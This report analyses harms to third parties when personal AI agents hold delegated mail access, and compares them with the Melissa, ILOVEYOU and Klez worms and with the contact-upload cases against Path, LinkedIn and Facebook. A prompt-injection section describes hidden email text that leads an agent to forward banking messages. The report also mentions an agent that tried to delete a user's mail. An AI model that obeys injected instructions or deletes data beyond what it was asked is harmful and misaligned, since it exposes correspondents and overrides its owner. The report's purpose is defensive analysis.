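# Harms to third parties when personal AI agents hold delegated access

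## What delegated access is and whom it exposes

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is AI software that reads data and takes actions for one person, using that person's accounts or devices. It might sort a mailbox, answer invitations or follow up on an unpaid invoice. Examples include ChatGPT with a mail account attached, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenClaw. An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and grants it access.

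Other people wrote much of what a mailbox holds. A sister describes her divorce, a client sends bank details, a colleague complains about a manager. In this report, the owner's correspondents are these people and anyone else whose messages, details or dealings are in the owner's accounts. They did not choose the agent, may not know that it exists and cannot switch it off. If the agent goes wrong, or an outsider takes it over, they suffer some of the damage. The email worms Melissa and ILOVEYOU exploited the same weakness long before AI agents, by mailing themselves to the contacts in their victims' address books. Whether the owner's consent can cover all these people is a moral question whose answer depends partly on how the access works.

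### How an owner connects an agent

Delegated access is permission for software to read or act in an account as the account's owner could, without having the owner's password. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the owner of a mailbox connects it to ChatGPT by picking an app, signing in to the mail service and reviewing the permissions ChatGPT requests. Once the owner approves, the mail service issues a digital key called an OAuth token. The agent's software sends the token with each request, and anyone who has it can usually use it.

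A token permits only the actions listed in its scope. Among the scopes Google publishes for Gmail, one lets an app "View your email messages and settings", another lets it "Send email on your behalf", and a broader one, gmail.modify, covers reading, composing and sending. Only the broadest scope also allows permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Google classes permission to send as "sensitive" and permission to read the whole mailbox as "restricted", which brings a stricter review and, for developers who store the data on servers, a security assessment. That ranking makes sense for protecting the owner's secrets, but someone who has just received a forged message from the owner's address might consider permission to send the greater risk.

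According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), ChatGPT requests gmail.modify, more than view-only access to calendar events, and permission to read contacts. The account owner cannot refuse individual permissions, because OpenAI requires approval of all of them for the chosen apps. For Microsoft accounts, OpenAI lists similar permissions and some for shared mailboxes, so one person's connection can give ChatGPT access to messages that people send to a whole team.

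These menus divide access by type of action and have no option for "messages from people who have agreed". Google offers narrower permissions for add-ons, which apply only while the add-on is running, but an agent that has to search years of mail cannot work within them.

Separate settings determine when the agent stops to ask. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, these run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and sending an email is among the actions that may need review. OpenAI explains that changing a setting only changes when ChatGPT asks before using the access it already has. OpenAI also describes tasks that owners can set to start automatically when new Gmail arrives. Depending on the conditions the owner sets, a stranger's email may be enough to start one. Disconnecting Gmail later does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories,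 including anything in them that a correspondent wrote.

Agents that run on the owner's computer can work without a token. Their tools may access the file system or run any command as the user, as Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). Many messaging programs store their history on the disk, so an agent with permission to read the whole disk can read that history too. This is true even if the service encrypts messages sent between phones, because that encryption does not hide them from software on a device that has already decrypted them.

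### Compromise and malfunction

Compromise means an outsider gains control of the agent, its token or its provider (the company that runs the agent), or steers the agent through text it reads.

Steering an agent through text is called prompt injection. The AI model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its owner had given them. The model itself only produces output, as Rescorla explains. A program around it, the wrapper, passes it the owner's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches mail. When the model's reply requests a tool, the wrapper runs it and feeds the result back without notifying the owner, repeating this until the model has an answer. Prompt injection works because the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model this way as one stream of text. Markers separate the parts, but no fixed rule makes the model obey one part and merely read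 the other. It has only tendencies from training, and nobody can reliably predict how those will carry over to a new input, especially one that an attacker has tuned.

Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message contains a sentence telling the agent to forward everything that mentions a bank account, written in white on a white background so that the owner doesn't see it. The model may treat the sentence as part of its task, and it already has the tools to search and send mail. Rescorla cites demonstrations of such attacks on Google Workspace and on AI browsers from Perplexity and OpenAI, and reports that no robust defence is known. Some designs assume that the model will follow the hidden instruction and restrict what it can do afterwards. These restrictions can stop the agent from forwarding the mail, but not from writing a slanted summary.

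A thief with a stolen token can use their own software, without any AI, to read or send whatever the scope allows. ChatGPT's approval prompts never appear because ChatGPT isn't involved. A breach of the provider can allow the same access on a larger scale, since the provider may hold tokens for many owners as well as copies of what their agents have read. According to Rescorla, owners of such agents give the provider the ability to act as them and have no real way to verify whether it has misused or leaked their data.

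An agent can also do damage without an outside attacker. Rescorla follows a common convention in calling such malfunctions "safety" problems and attacks "security" problems, and mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. The distinction affects who is to blame and which remedies would work, since better protection of tokens does not stop a model from misreading a request. Either kind of failure, though, may harm a correspondent in the same way, by leaking or losing a message.

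### Four harms to correspondents

An agent with delegated access can expose what third parties wrote to its owner, even when no attacker is involved. If it leaks a friend's diagnosis, the owner suffers some embarrassment, but the friend loses the secret. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 people in the United States one of six everyday writing tasks, had them draft a response, and then showed them an AI agent's version. In one task the agent, helping a friend with a job opening, revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. In another it posted details of a therapist's patient on Facebook. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in the participants' own drafts to 38.4% when the researchers counted people who preferred the agent's version, and to 55.0% when they added those who thought both were good. The researchers picked cases in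 which the agent had leaked every sensitive item, and they used models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents leak. They are better evidence of how reliably owners would catch a leak, because many participants had the leak in front of them and judged the text on its tone or wording.

**Correspondents can be harmed by messages sent in the owner's name.** An attacker can exploit their trust in the owner's address to make them pay a false invoice or answer a question they would have refused from a stranger, even if none of their own information has leaked. The correspondent loses the money, while the owner loses reputation and perhaps a friendship. A malfunctioning agent can cause milder harm by accepting an offer the owner never meant to accept, which the other side then relies on.

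A message from a compromised agent may carry a malicious link, or hidden instructions aimed at the recipient's own agent. This can spread further than a forged message, because the recipient can become the next point of attack and expose their own correspondents, people the first agent's owner has never heard of. That owner may lose nothing and notice nothing. An attacker has to write the malicious content, but an agent that is working as designed might still forward it.

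**Decisions or deletions that affect third parties.** An agent can harm people without disclosing or forging anything, by misranking job applications, filing a tenant's complaint as junk or deleting the only copy of a shared document. The cause can be a mistake or an attacker's prompt injection. Rescorla describes academic papers with hidden text demanding a positive review, and if such a trick works in a hiring inbox, honest applicants lose out. This kind of harm may be the hardest to discover, since the applicant gets no reply and the owner sees nothing wrong in the inbox.

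### Interdependent privacy

Researchers use the term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's privacy depends on other people's choices. Biczók and Chia coined it in *Interdependent Privacy* (2013). Humbert and Huguenin, in *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*, think Biczók and Chia probably adapted it from "interdependent security", the study of how one party's weak defences endanger others. Researchers first applied the idea to apps on social networks such as Facebook. Humbert and Huguenin trace the problem to two sources. Some data include several people directly, as a group photo does, and some data about one person allow inferences about another, as a genome does about a sibling. Mail mostly belongs to the first group, though an agent that reads enough of it could also infer things that nobody wrote down.

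Economists would call the result a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, apply the idea to doorbell cameras, whose owners gain security while neighbours and visitors lose privacy. They find that legal remedies almost always go to the device's users, although they also cite a neighbour who won in a UK court in 2021. Mail differs from a doorbell in one respect that favours the owner, because the correspondent chose to send the message to that person.

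Harkous and Aberer (2017), in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them*, estimated how much access companies gain to Google Drive users' files through apps installed by the users and by their collaborators. For each user, they calculated the fraction of files each company could read and added up the fractions, so one company with access to everything counts as 1. Among 183 users who shared at least 5% of their files, the median was 1.00 from apps the users had installed themselves and 1.39 from apps their collaborators had installed. Among those who shared at least 60%, the collaborators' contribution was 523% higher than the users' own. These figures are estimates because Harkous and Aberer did not know which apps the collaborators had, and gave each one the apps of a random user in the dataset.

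An agent might in principle do better than a file-reading app, by noticing whose information it is about to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on invented situations involving data such as group chats, contact lists and calendars. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but five of the eight scored below 77% on whether sharing it was appropriate. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind current models. The test is also lopsided, because the correct answer to the sharing question was always no, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

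### The chance that some agent can read a person's messages

Let p be the share of people who connect an agent to their messages, and suppose someone has k correspondents. Any one of them has no agent with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, none of them has one with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one agent can read that person's messages is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 100, this is about 63% when p is 1% and 99.4% when p is 5%. The formula does not include the person's own decision, so refusing to use an agent does not change the result.

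The formula has a precedent. In 2018 Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues, in *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications*, used it to estimate how often a friend's app could collect a user's data. For an app with 10 million users on a network of 1.1 billion, and a user with 200 friends, they put the chance above 78%. (Those inputs actually give about 84%.)

Independence is the weak assumption, because people pick up software from their friends and colleagues. Suppose that p is still 1% overall, but 4% of the people around a fifth of the population have agents, compared with 0.25% of the people around everyone else. With 100 correspondents each, the first group has a 98% chance that at least one correspondent has an agent, and the rest have a 22% chance. The average is 37% instead of 63%. But clustering does not always lower the figure. Symeonidis and colleagues simulated networks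 in which a few people have very many friends, and made people likelier to install an app that their friends had. The well-connected people installed it more often, and each installation reached more people.

An agent's access to a person's messages does not by itself mean that the person is harmed. Each agent sees only what its own owner exchanged with the person, and most agents may never leak anything. If p is 5% and each agent independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year (an invented figure), a person with 100 correspondents has about a 5% chance that at least one agent holding their messages is compromised. If one provider instead runs all the agents, and has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes every connected mailbox, the yearly chance for any one person drops to about 1%, but a single breach affects nearly everyone at once.

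## Melissa and ILOVEYOU: worms that mailed themselves to the victim's address book

In December 1987 a student in Germany wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screens of IBM mainframes, and sent it to some friends. A comment in the code told recipients to run it, since reading it was no fun. When they did, the program drew the tree, but it also searched two of their files for the people and computers they regularly contacted, and sent a copy to each. The program didn't scramble or delete anything, according to the security company Sophos (2022), but the copies alone overloaded the networks. Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999) described it as a possible ancestor of Melissa, which did much the same to users of Microsoft's mail program Outlook in 1999.

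### How the worms used Outlook

Melissa appeared on 26 March 1999 in a Word document attached to an email. Word documents can contain macros, small programs that automate repetitive commands. According to CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles computer security incidents, Melissa ran when a recipient opened the document with macros switched on. It first lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then used Outlook to mail the infected document to the first 50 entries in each address book that the user could open. Finally, it infected the template that Word uses for new documents, so that whatever the victim wrote next also contained the macro. If a colleague opened one of those files, Melissa could send the victim's own document to the colleague's contacts.

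ILOVEYOU followed on 4 May 2000. Its attachment was a script, a short program that Windows runs when someone double-clicks it. The script used Outlook to send itself to every entry in every address book, whereas Melissa had used only the first 50. It also replaced pictures and other files on the victim's disk with copies of itself. CERT/CC (2000) warned that recovering these files would be difficult and perhaps impossible because they had been overwritten, not deleted.

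A program on a personal computer of the time could usually do anything the person who started it could do, and Outlook let other programs read contacts and send mail through it. Businesses used this feature to build their own tools. Melissa and ILOVEYOU used it to mail themselves to the victim's contacts, so neither worm had to break into a mail account. They had something very like delegated access, although no one had granted it.

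The messages were convincing because they came from the account of someone the recipient knew. Melissa put that person's full name in the subject line, and the text began "Here is that document you asked for". CERT/CC noted that people who received ILOVEYOU would "most likely recognize the sender", and advised them not to run code that arrived by email, whoever had sent it. The usual precaution of checking the sender's address didn't help, because an address shows which account sent a message but not whether its owner meant to send it. The same precaution failed in 2017 against a worm disguised as a Google Docs invitation.

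### The condition for spread

Suppose that each infected computer sends m messages, and that a share q of the recipients open the file and run it. Each infection then causes, on average,

R = m × q

new ones. If R is above 1, the number of new infections grows from one round to the next, and if it is below 1 the outbreak dies out. With 50 messages, a worm grows if more than 2% of recipients run the file. At 4%, R is 2, so one infected computer leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth round. At 1%, R is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches only two computers on average, counting the first.

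The threshold is low enough that the worm can keep spreading even when most people behave sensibly. If 2 of every 50 recipients (4%) open the file, the number of new infections still doubles with each round of mailing.

ILOVEYOU needed fewer careless recipients because it mailed itself to everyone in the address book. With 200 entries, 0.5% of recipients was enough. Mailing lists lower that percentage further, since one entry may reach hundreds of people. But q must exclude recipients whose computers cannot pass the worm on. If half of Melissa's recipients did not have Outlook, more than 4% of the other half had to open the document. The formula also assumes that every message reaches someone new, but friends tend to have friends in common. Many copies therefore go to people who already have one, and growth slows as fewer new recipients remain.

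### A real address-book network

In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) studied how far such a worm could travel among real people. They collected address books from a university computer system with 27,841 users and dropped everyone who had not read their mail in the previous 90 days, which left 16,881. They drew a link from A to B if B's address was in A's address book, since that is the direction a worm would travel. Only 23% of the links ran both ways, so people often appeared in the address book of someone whose address they had not saved.

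The average user had 3.38 outgoing links to others at the university. Newman and colleagues used the rule of thumb that a virus spreads when this number is above 1, which the network easily exceeded. That rule assumes that every recipient runs the file. At an average of 3.38 messages, about 30% of recipients would have to run it for the worm to spread, far more than Melissa's 2%. The real threshold was probably lower, because the researchers had removed all links to people outside the university. Users with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's, which made them both more likely to receive a worm and better able to spread it.

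For the worst case, Newman and colleagues assumed that everyone would run the file and that no antivirus software would stop it. An epidemic would then infect between 9,108 and 9,132 users, about 54% of the network. The researchers found address books for only 4,581 users, so at least 4,500 of the people at risk, roughly half, had no known address book. These people could lose files to the worm because others had listed them as contacts, even if they kept no list themselves.

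The study also found that protecting users at random, which is roughly what happens when people decide individually whether to install antivirus software, barely reduced the largest possible outbreak until a great many users were protected. Protecting the 10% or so with the largest address books made almost everyone safe. Most people's precautions therefore did little to protect strangers, while carelessness by someone with hundreds of contacts could put many other people at risk.

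These figures describe one university, and they fit some worms better than others. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* criticised the study for leaving out mailing lists, which can add a huge number of links, and noted that most email worms send themselves to every address they find on a computer, not only those in the address book. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, a follow-up from the group behind the original study, describes ILOVEYOU as spreading through address books and a later worm, Klez, as spreading between people who have recently exchanged mail. Keeping no address book offers little protection against a worm like Klez.

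### Who was harmed, and how much

Melissa reached at least 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations within three days, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony by the audit office of the US Congress. The count is a minimum because it includes only cases reported to CERT/CC. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. Some organisations took their mail systems offline, so even careful employees lost email. GAO had heard of no permanent damage and no leak of sensitive government data, but noted that the government had no process for collecting such information. CERT/CC (1999) confirmed in an FAQ that Melissa could leak confidential documents under some circumstances, but there is no good evidence of how often this happened.

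The best-known damage figure for Melissa, more than $80 million, comes from the plea agreement of its author, David L. Smith, so prosecutors never had to prove it at trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) thanks a company in Virginia for a survey that included a damage analysis, which may be the source of the figure. The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months* gave a much higher estimate of $1.2 billion. When Congress asked about the damage almost two months after the outbreak, GAO (1999) could give only CERT/CC's count of affected computers and organisations.

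Estimates for ILOVEYOU were even further apart, from $100 million to over $10 billion. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) reported this range but said the agency had no basis for judging the overall loss. Lost working time and customer confidence are hard to price, and companies seldom disclose all their losses. CERT/CC had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems by 8 May, which is again a minimum. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* repeats a claim that the worm obstructed 21% of computer workplaces in Germany, though "obstructed" could mean anything from a destroyed disk to a few hours of slow service.

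GAO's interviews with US agencies give a better idea of the harm. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million copies, and email in parts of the department was disrupted for up to six days. One of its officials said that if a disease outbreak had occurred at the same time, the department would have had no computer communications. At NASA, the worm damaged at least 1,000 files, some of which NASA could not restore from backups. The Department of Labor spent more than 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time on recovery. Outside the US government, the worm affected the British Parliament, Belgium's banking system, school systems and credit unions. Many people who depended on these institutions probably had no contact with anyone who opened the attachment.

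### Microsoft's remedy and its cost

Critics blamed Outlook for letting the worms spread too easily. On 15 May 2000, eleven days after ILOVEYOU appeared, Microsoft (2000) announced an update for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000, which it released on 7 June after a delay. The update blocked several types of attachment that can contain programs and disabled most scripts in messages. It also added the Object Model Guard, which warned the user whenever another program tried to read the address book or send mail through Outlook. Blocking attachments reduced q, the share of recipients who run the file, and the warnings reduced m, the number of messages that an infected computer sends.

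The warnings were meant to be hard to ignore. Microsoft's *OL2000* explains that when a program tried to send a message, the user could click "No" at once but had to wait five seconds before clicking "Yes". ILOVEYOU sent its messages one at a time, so with 200 contacts it would have needed 200 approvals and almost 17 minutes of waiting. Melissa addressed a single message to 50 people, so it might have spread with far fewer clicks. The user could also let a program read contacts for up to ten minutes at a time.

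Legitimate programs set off the same warnings. A club that used its own software to send a separate newsletter to each of 200 members needed 200 clicks to approve them, just as the worm would for 200 messages. Microsoft acknowledged that organisations had built thousands of custom tools on Outlook, and called it an "unprecedented step" to limit popular functions. Outlook's own Team Folders, used for shared work, now produced warnings too. Some disabled users may have lost the most, because the update blocked the way certain assistive programs pressed the Send button for them, as Microsoft warned in a separate notice. Redmond Channel Partner suggested in *Microsoft Releases Love Bug Fix* (2000) that the fix might affect users more than the worms had.

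Users and developers soon looked for ways around Outlook's warnings. Slipstick, a website about Outlook, lists a tool called ClickYes Pro that lets chosen programs send mail and read addresses automatically, and another that developers can use to avoid the warnings. Such tools are useful for people who send newsletters, but the warnings also protected the user's contacts, and nobody asked the contacts before turning the warnings off. Owners of AI agents face the same choice when they set ChatGPT to "Always ask" or "Allow all actions".

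At first, the guard did not protect everyone, because users of the two existing versions of Outlook had to download the update themselves. Microsoft then built it into Outlook 2002 and 2003 and switched it on by default. The guard only blocked programs that tried to work through Outlook. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* points out that a person could still send a virus. A worm could also avoid the guard by sending mail without using Outlook.

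### Klez and the people it framed

Klez, which first appeared in 2001, had its own program for sending mail and forged the sender's address, using addresses it found on the infected computer. According to the University of Rochester, many viruses of this period collected all the addresses they could find and picked two at random, one as the supposed sender and the other as the recipient. Often these two people were connected only through a third person who had both addresses on an infected machine.

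Suppose Ana's computer has Klez and sends Ben a message that appears to come from Carla. Ben blames Carla, whose computer is clean and who may never have heard of him. Nobody tells Ana, so her computer keeps spreading the worm. During the Melissa outbreak, CERT/CC had encouraged recipients to contact the apparent sender, which was good advice when the sender's computer was the infected one but led to false accusations with Klez.

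Antivirus programs made these accusations on a large scale. Many companies ran them on mail servers, where they replied automatically to infected messages, and Lemos (2002) reported that the Klez.h variant was causing a flood of warnings to the wrong people. According to the Associated Press' *Virus infects federal e-mail messages*, Klez also sent hundreds of emails in the name of the US State Department's public affairs office, some of them to police and news organisations.

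There is no reliable estimate of how much harm these accusations did, and most were probably only a nuisance. But people in Carla's position could have done nothing to avoid them. They could be accused because someone else had kept their address, even if they had opened no attachment and owned no computer that Klez could infect.

### Who was responsible

Smith had posted Melissa to an internet newsgroup from a stolen America Online account, and at first many people assumed the account belonged to the virus's author. After a tip from America Online, police arrested Smith within a week of the outbreak. In December 1999 Smith pleaded guilty to a federal charge of knowingly spreading a virus with intent to cause damage and a New Jersey charge of computer theft. Federal guidelines suggested 46 to 57 months in prison. In May 2002 the federal judge imposed 20 months and a $5,000 fine, after prosecutors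 asked for a large reduction because Smith had helped with other investigations. The state sentence ended at the same time as the federal one and added a $2,500 fine, according to the Associated Press' *Virus Creator Gets Another 20-Month Sentence*.

Prosecutors dropped the charges against Onel de Guzman, who wrote ILOVEYOU in the Philippines, because the country had no law against releasing such a program in May 2000. The legislature passed one within months, too late to apply to him.

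The people who wrote the worms were plainly to blame, whether or not a court could punish them. Microsoft's share of the blame is more debatable. It did not write the worms, and its customers valued the openness that the worms exploited. But Microsoft could change the design for millions of people at once, which no user could do, and the Christmas Tree program had shown the danger more than a decade earlier.

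The victims whose computers sent the mail had not authorised it. They had opened a file, usually because they thought a friend had sent it. But the worms would have reached far fewer people without access to the victims' address books and the use of their names. A person can therefore be a cause of harm to their correspondents without being much to blame for it.

Melissa had already been front-page news when ILOVEYOU spread in May 2000. GAO found that training had made people at the Departments of Commerce and Justice suspicious of unexpected mail, so few of them ran the worm. Victims who ran it despite such training were more careless than those who had never heard of a mail worm.

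The owner of a personal agent has less of an excuse than the worms' victims in that the owner chose to give software access to the account and had time to think about the risks. But the owner may also have less chance to prevent the damage. Each victim could have prevented it by not opening the file, whereas an agent that reads mail on its own may act on a malicious message before its owner has seen it.

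## Apps that uploaded their users' address books

The mail worms took address books without permission, but social networks later asked for them. Millions of people agreed, because uploading a contact list is a quick way to find out which friends have joined. The upload also gives the company the details of friends who haven't joined. Regulators and courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on several companies that collected address books this way, and they disagree about whether such companies wrong their users or the people in the address books.

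### What an upload contains

Path was a social network where people shared a private journal with up to 150 friends. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), version 2.0 of its iPhone app copied whatever the user's address book held on each contact: names, postal addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, Facebook and Twitter usernames, and dates of birth.

An email account can hold even more contacts. Google used to add an address to a Gmail user's contacts automatically whenever the user replied to it or forwarded it a message, as Koh (2014) noted in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, a ruling in a lawsuit about LinkedIn's imports. An upload could therefore include a landlord, a clinic or a former partner whom the user had never deliberately saved.

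Uploads reveal more when a company combines them. Suppose Dana has never joined a social network. Dana's brother uploads an entry with a birthday and a home address, a colleague uploads one with a work email address, and a third person uploads one labeled "Dana AA sponsor". All three entries contain Dana's phone number, so the company can merge them into one record, which journalists often call a shadow profile. The company also learns that these three people know Dana. If forty employees of one hospital upload Dana's number, the company can guess that Dana works there. Dana supplied none of this information and has no account in which to see or correct it.

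The formula for the chance that some agent can read a person's messages also gives the chance that someone uploads a person's phone number. If 100 people have Dana's number and each has a 10% chance of uploading it, the chance that at least one does is 99.997%, and the company receives about ten copies on average.

Facebook told new members that it might use imported contacts "to generate suggestions for you or others", in a notice quoted in Constellation Research's *Germany rules Facebook’s “Find Friends” function unlawful*. If Dana joins such a service, it can immediately suggest the brother, the colleague and the third person. The notice is good evidence that Facebook stored contacts and used them for people other than the uploader, but it is not evidence that Facebook built full profiles of non-members.

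### Why hashing phone numbers hides little

Some services store or upload hashes of phone numbers instead of the numbers. A hash function turns an input into a random-looking string of fixed length, and there is no known practical way to reverse a good one. But the same input always gives the same hash. Services need this to match contacts with registered users, and anyone else can use it to find the number behind a hash by hashing possible numbers until one matches.

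There are not many numbers to guess. A US phone number has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the three digits after it can begin with 0 or 1. That leaves at most

8 × 10² × 8 × 10² × 10⁴ = 6.4 billion

numbers. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second, which a single graphics card can do with common hash functions, would try them all in 6.4 seconds.

Adding a secret value to each number before hashing stops outsiders who don't know the value, but the service can't match contacts unless it knows the value or controls a system that does. A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little. If each hash takes a thousandth of a second, one processor would need 74 days to try every US number, but a thousand processors would need less than two hours.

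An attacker may not need the hashes if the service matches phone numbers to profiles for its users. A German court decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) describes how Facebook let people compare the contacts on their phones with the numbers it held, even numbers that members had not made public. By default, anyone could find a member by phone number. Scrapers exploited this by uploading numbers they had generated and recording which profiles Facebook matched to them.

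### Path and the promise to its users

Path's "Add Friends" screen offered to find friends from the phone's contacts or from Facebook, or to invite them by email or text. The FTC alleged that, whichever option the user chose, Path had already copied the address book when the user first opened the new version of the app, and that it did so again at each new sign-in. Its privacy policy mentioned only the automatic collection of technical details such as the browser type. Path ended the practice on 8 February 2012, and the FTC announced a settlement a year later.

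Path paid an $800,000 civil penalty for violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which requires a parent's consent before a service knowingly collects personal information from children under 13. Path had about 3,000 such users. Some of the information came from the children's own address books, which the Justice Department counted as happening more than 3,000 times. Path paid no penalty for the general copying of address books, but it had to stop misrepresenting its practices, set up a privacy programme and obtain an independent assessment every other year for 20 years. It had already deleted the contacts, and it settled without admitting a violation. Neither the users nor their contacts received any of the money, because it was a civil penalty.

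The address-book charges accused Path of deceiving its users. Those charges would have had no basis if Path had described the upload accurately and waited for users to choose it, but their contacts' birthdays and home addresses would still have reached Path's servers.

### LinkedIn and the cost to its users' reputations

In the LinkedIn case, the company did ask its members for access. A new member who signed up with a Gmail address saw a Google screen requesting access to "Google Contacts" for LinkedIn, with buttons for "Allow" and "No thanks". LinkedIn later listed the contacts who had not joined, with every box already ticked ("1132 Selected" in one example from the complaint). If the member clicked "Add to Network", LinkedIn sent each of these people an invitation in the member's name. Anyone who had not joined after a week received a second email, and after another week a third.

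Nine members sued in 2013, arguing among other things that LinkedIn had broken federal laws against intercepting messages and accessing stored ones. In June 2014 Koh dismissed these claims because a reasonable user who pressed "Allow" would have understood that LinkedIn was collecting the addresses. The request was clear, it came immediately before the collection, and users could refuse and still join. The members also complained that LinkedIn had not disclosed its plan to keep the addresses indefinitely, but Koh found that irrelevant to consent under those laws.

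Koh also rejected a claim under California's computer-access law. LinkedIn had not asked for a Google password when the member was already signed in to Google, and Koh held that skipping this step did not bypass a technical barrier. The same reasoning might protect an agent that works in its owner's signed-in browser.

The members did better with a claim under California's right of publicity, which protects people against others using their names for profit without consent. Koh found that they had agreed to the first invitation, but that nothing on the screens mentioned reminders and LinkedIn had promised not to "email anyone without your permission", so they could pursue the claim. Koh reasoned that a recommendation from a friend has commercial value, and that the reminders could also damage members' reputations by making them look like people who spam others or can't take a hint. Under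 this reasoning, the recipients' annoyance matters only because it harms the member whose name is on the email.

Even users sometimes failed to show harm. In an earlier case, *Cohen v. Facebook*, users complained that Facebook had told their friends that they had used its friend finder. Another judge in the same court dismissed the complaint because the users had not shown that the disclosure harmed them.

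Koh (2016) approved LinkedIn's $13 million settlement in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*. The class had about 20.8 million people, so the settlement came to roughly 63 cents each before legal costs, but so few people claimed that each claimant was due about $20. LinkedIn also had to disclose the two reminders and let members cancel them.

In an earlier order, *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California limited the class to members who had used the feature to import contacts and email non-members. Recipients who had never used the feature were therefore excluded and received no payment, however many reminders they got. Some members spoke up for the people they had invited. One told the court that the reminders invaded "the privacy of the people in my contacts", and another said that they pestered people the member respected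 professionally.

In a separate lawsuit, *Lea v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn's emails also displayed the names and pictures of members who were neither senders nor recipients, most of whom had never uploaded their contacts (Loeb & Loeb, 2015).

### Facebook's friend finder in Germany

German courts reached a different result on a similar feature. In 2010, Facebook's friend finder imported a member's contacts and sent invitations in the member's name to those who had not joined. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued, and on 14 January 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the invitations were harassing advertising and therefore illegal. According to vzbv's *Landmark judgment of the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH)* (2016), the recipients had not consented to this use of their data. vzbv had won the case and was keen to stress its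 importance, but the law firm Noerr describes the ruling the same way in *German Federal Court of Justice* (2016).

Facebook was responsible for the invitation emails even though they carried the member's name. According to a German summary by vzbv (2014), the Berlin appeal court treated the invitations in 2014 as Facebook's own advertising because Facebook had provided the referral function for that purpose. Both courts also found that Facebook had misled its members about how it would use their contacts.

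The first LinkedIn invitation was acceptable in California because the sender had agreed to it, but a similar Facebook invitation was unlawful in Germany because the recipient hadn't agreed to receive it. vzbv won an injunction, but the German recipients got no money either. Facebook had already started letting new users choose whom to invite, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *“Are your friends already on Facebook?” violates competition law*. A Berlin court fined Facebook €100,000 a few weeks later, but over a clause in its terms about users' photos and other content.

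The Federal Court's ruling on Facebook's invitations rests on a law about unfair advertising, so it would protect the people an agent writes to only in some situations. When an agent emails a plumber on its owner's behalf, the provider is not obviously advertising anything, but the email would resemble Facebook's invitations much more closely if it included a line inviting the plumber to try the agent.

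On 24 February 2026 a Berlin regional court went beyond the invitations and ruled on the collection of non-users' data. Digital Watch's *Meta data processing ruled unlawful in Germany* reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. Meta could not justify the processing by consent, contract or its own legitimate interests, and non-users had no reason to expect it. Meta could still appeal when PUPUWEB reported the ruling. The day before the ruling, another chamber of the court had restricted WhatsApp's transfers of user data to Facebook but refused to order the deletion of data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Berlin II Regional Court ordered WhatsApp to refrain from data disclosures*.

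### The boy who had to ask twenty people

In 2017 a family court in the German town of Bad Hersfeld tried to make an 11-year-old WhatsApp user ask his contacts for permission to share their numbers with the company. The case began as a dispute between his separated parents over the father's visits. The father argued that the boy's use of WhatsApp was illegal because the app sent the company the numbers of everyone in his phone, and none of them had agreed. The boy had about 20 contacts, according to Mein-MMO's *WhatsApp court ruling*.

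The court accepted this argument and on 15 May 2017 ordered the mother to obtain written consent from all of the boy's contacts or remove WhatsApp from his phone. *Use of WhatsApp violating data privacy laws* (Jacobs and Schläfer, 2017) explains that she also had to keep checking that every contact had agreed. In the court's view, a user who allowed the continuous transfer without first asking the contacts was committing a wrong against them. The law firm Luther (2017) said that WhatsApp users might face formal legal warnings as a result. The court awarded the contacts no compensation, and their role in the case was to give or refuse written consent.

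The decision caused a "heated debate", according to klicksafe's *WhatsApp*. One objection is that a family court used its child-protection powers to settle a general question of privacy law. Another is that European data protection law does not cover purely personal or household activities, which may well include a boy's contact list. The order also made a mother and child responsible for a system that WhatsApp had designed and could change for everyone. The decision came from a low-level court and concerned one family, so it did not bind other courts or other WhatsApp users.

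Even so, the court had taken WhatsApp's terms more seriously than most users did. One clause read "You confirm that you are authorized to provide us with such phone numbers", and hardly anyone can have asked all their contacts before accepting it. The clause let WhatsApp blame users without giving their contacts any say. Collecting signed consent from 20 people is tedious but possible. Requiring it for an agent connected to a mailbox with several thousand correspondents, many of them strangers or no longer reachable, would amount to a ban.

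### WhatsApp and the numbers of non-users

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises WhatsApp for the EU, held the company responsible. In 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain properly how it used personal data, including the phone numbers of people who did not use the app. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

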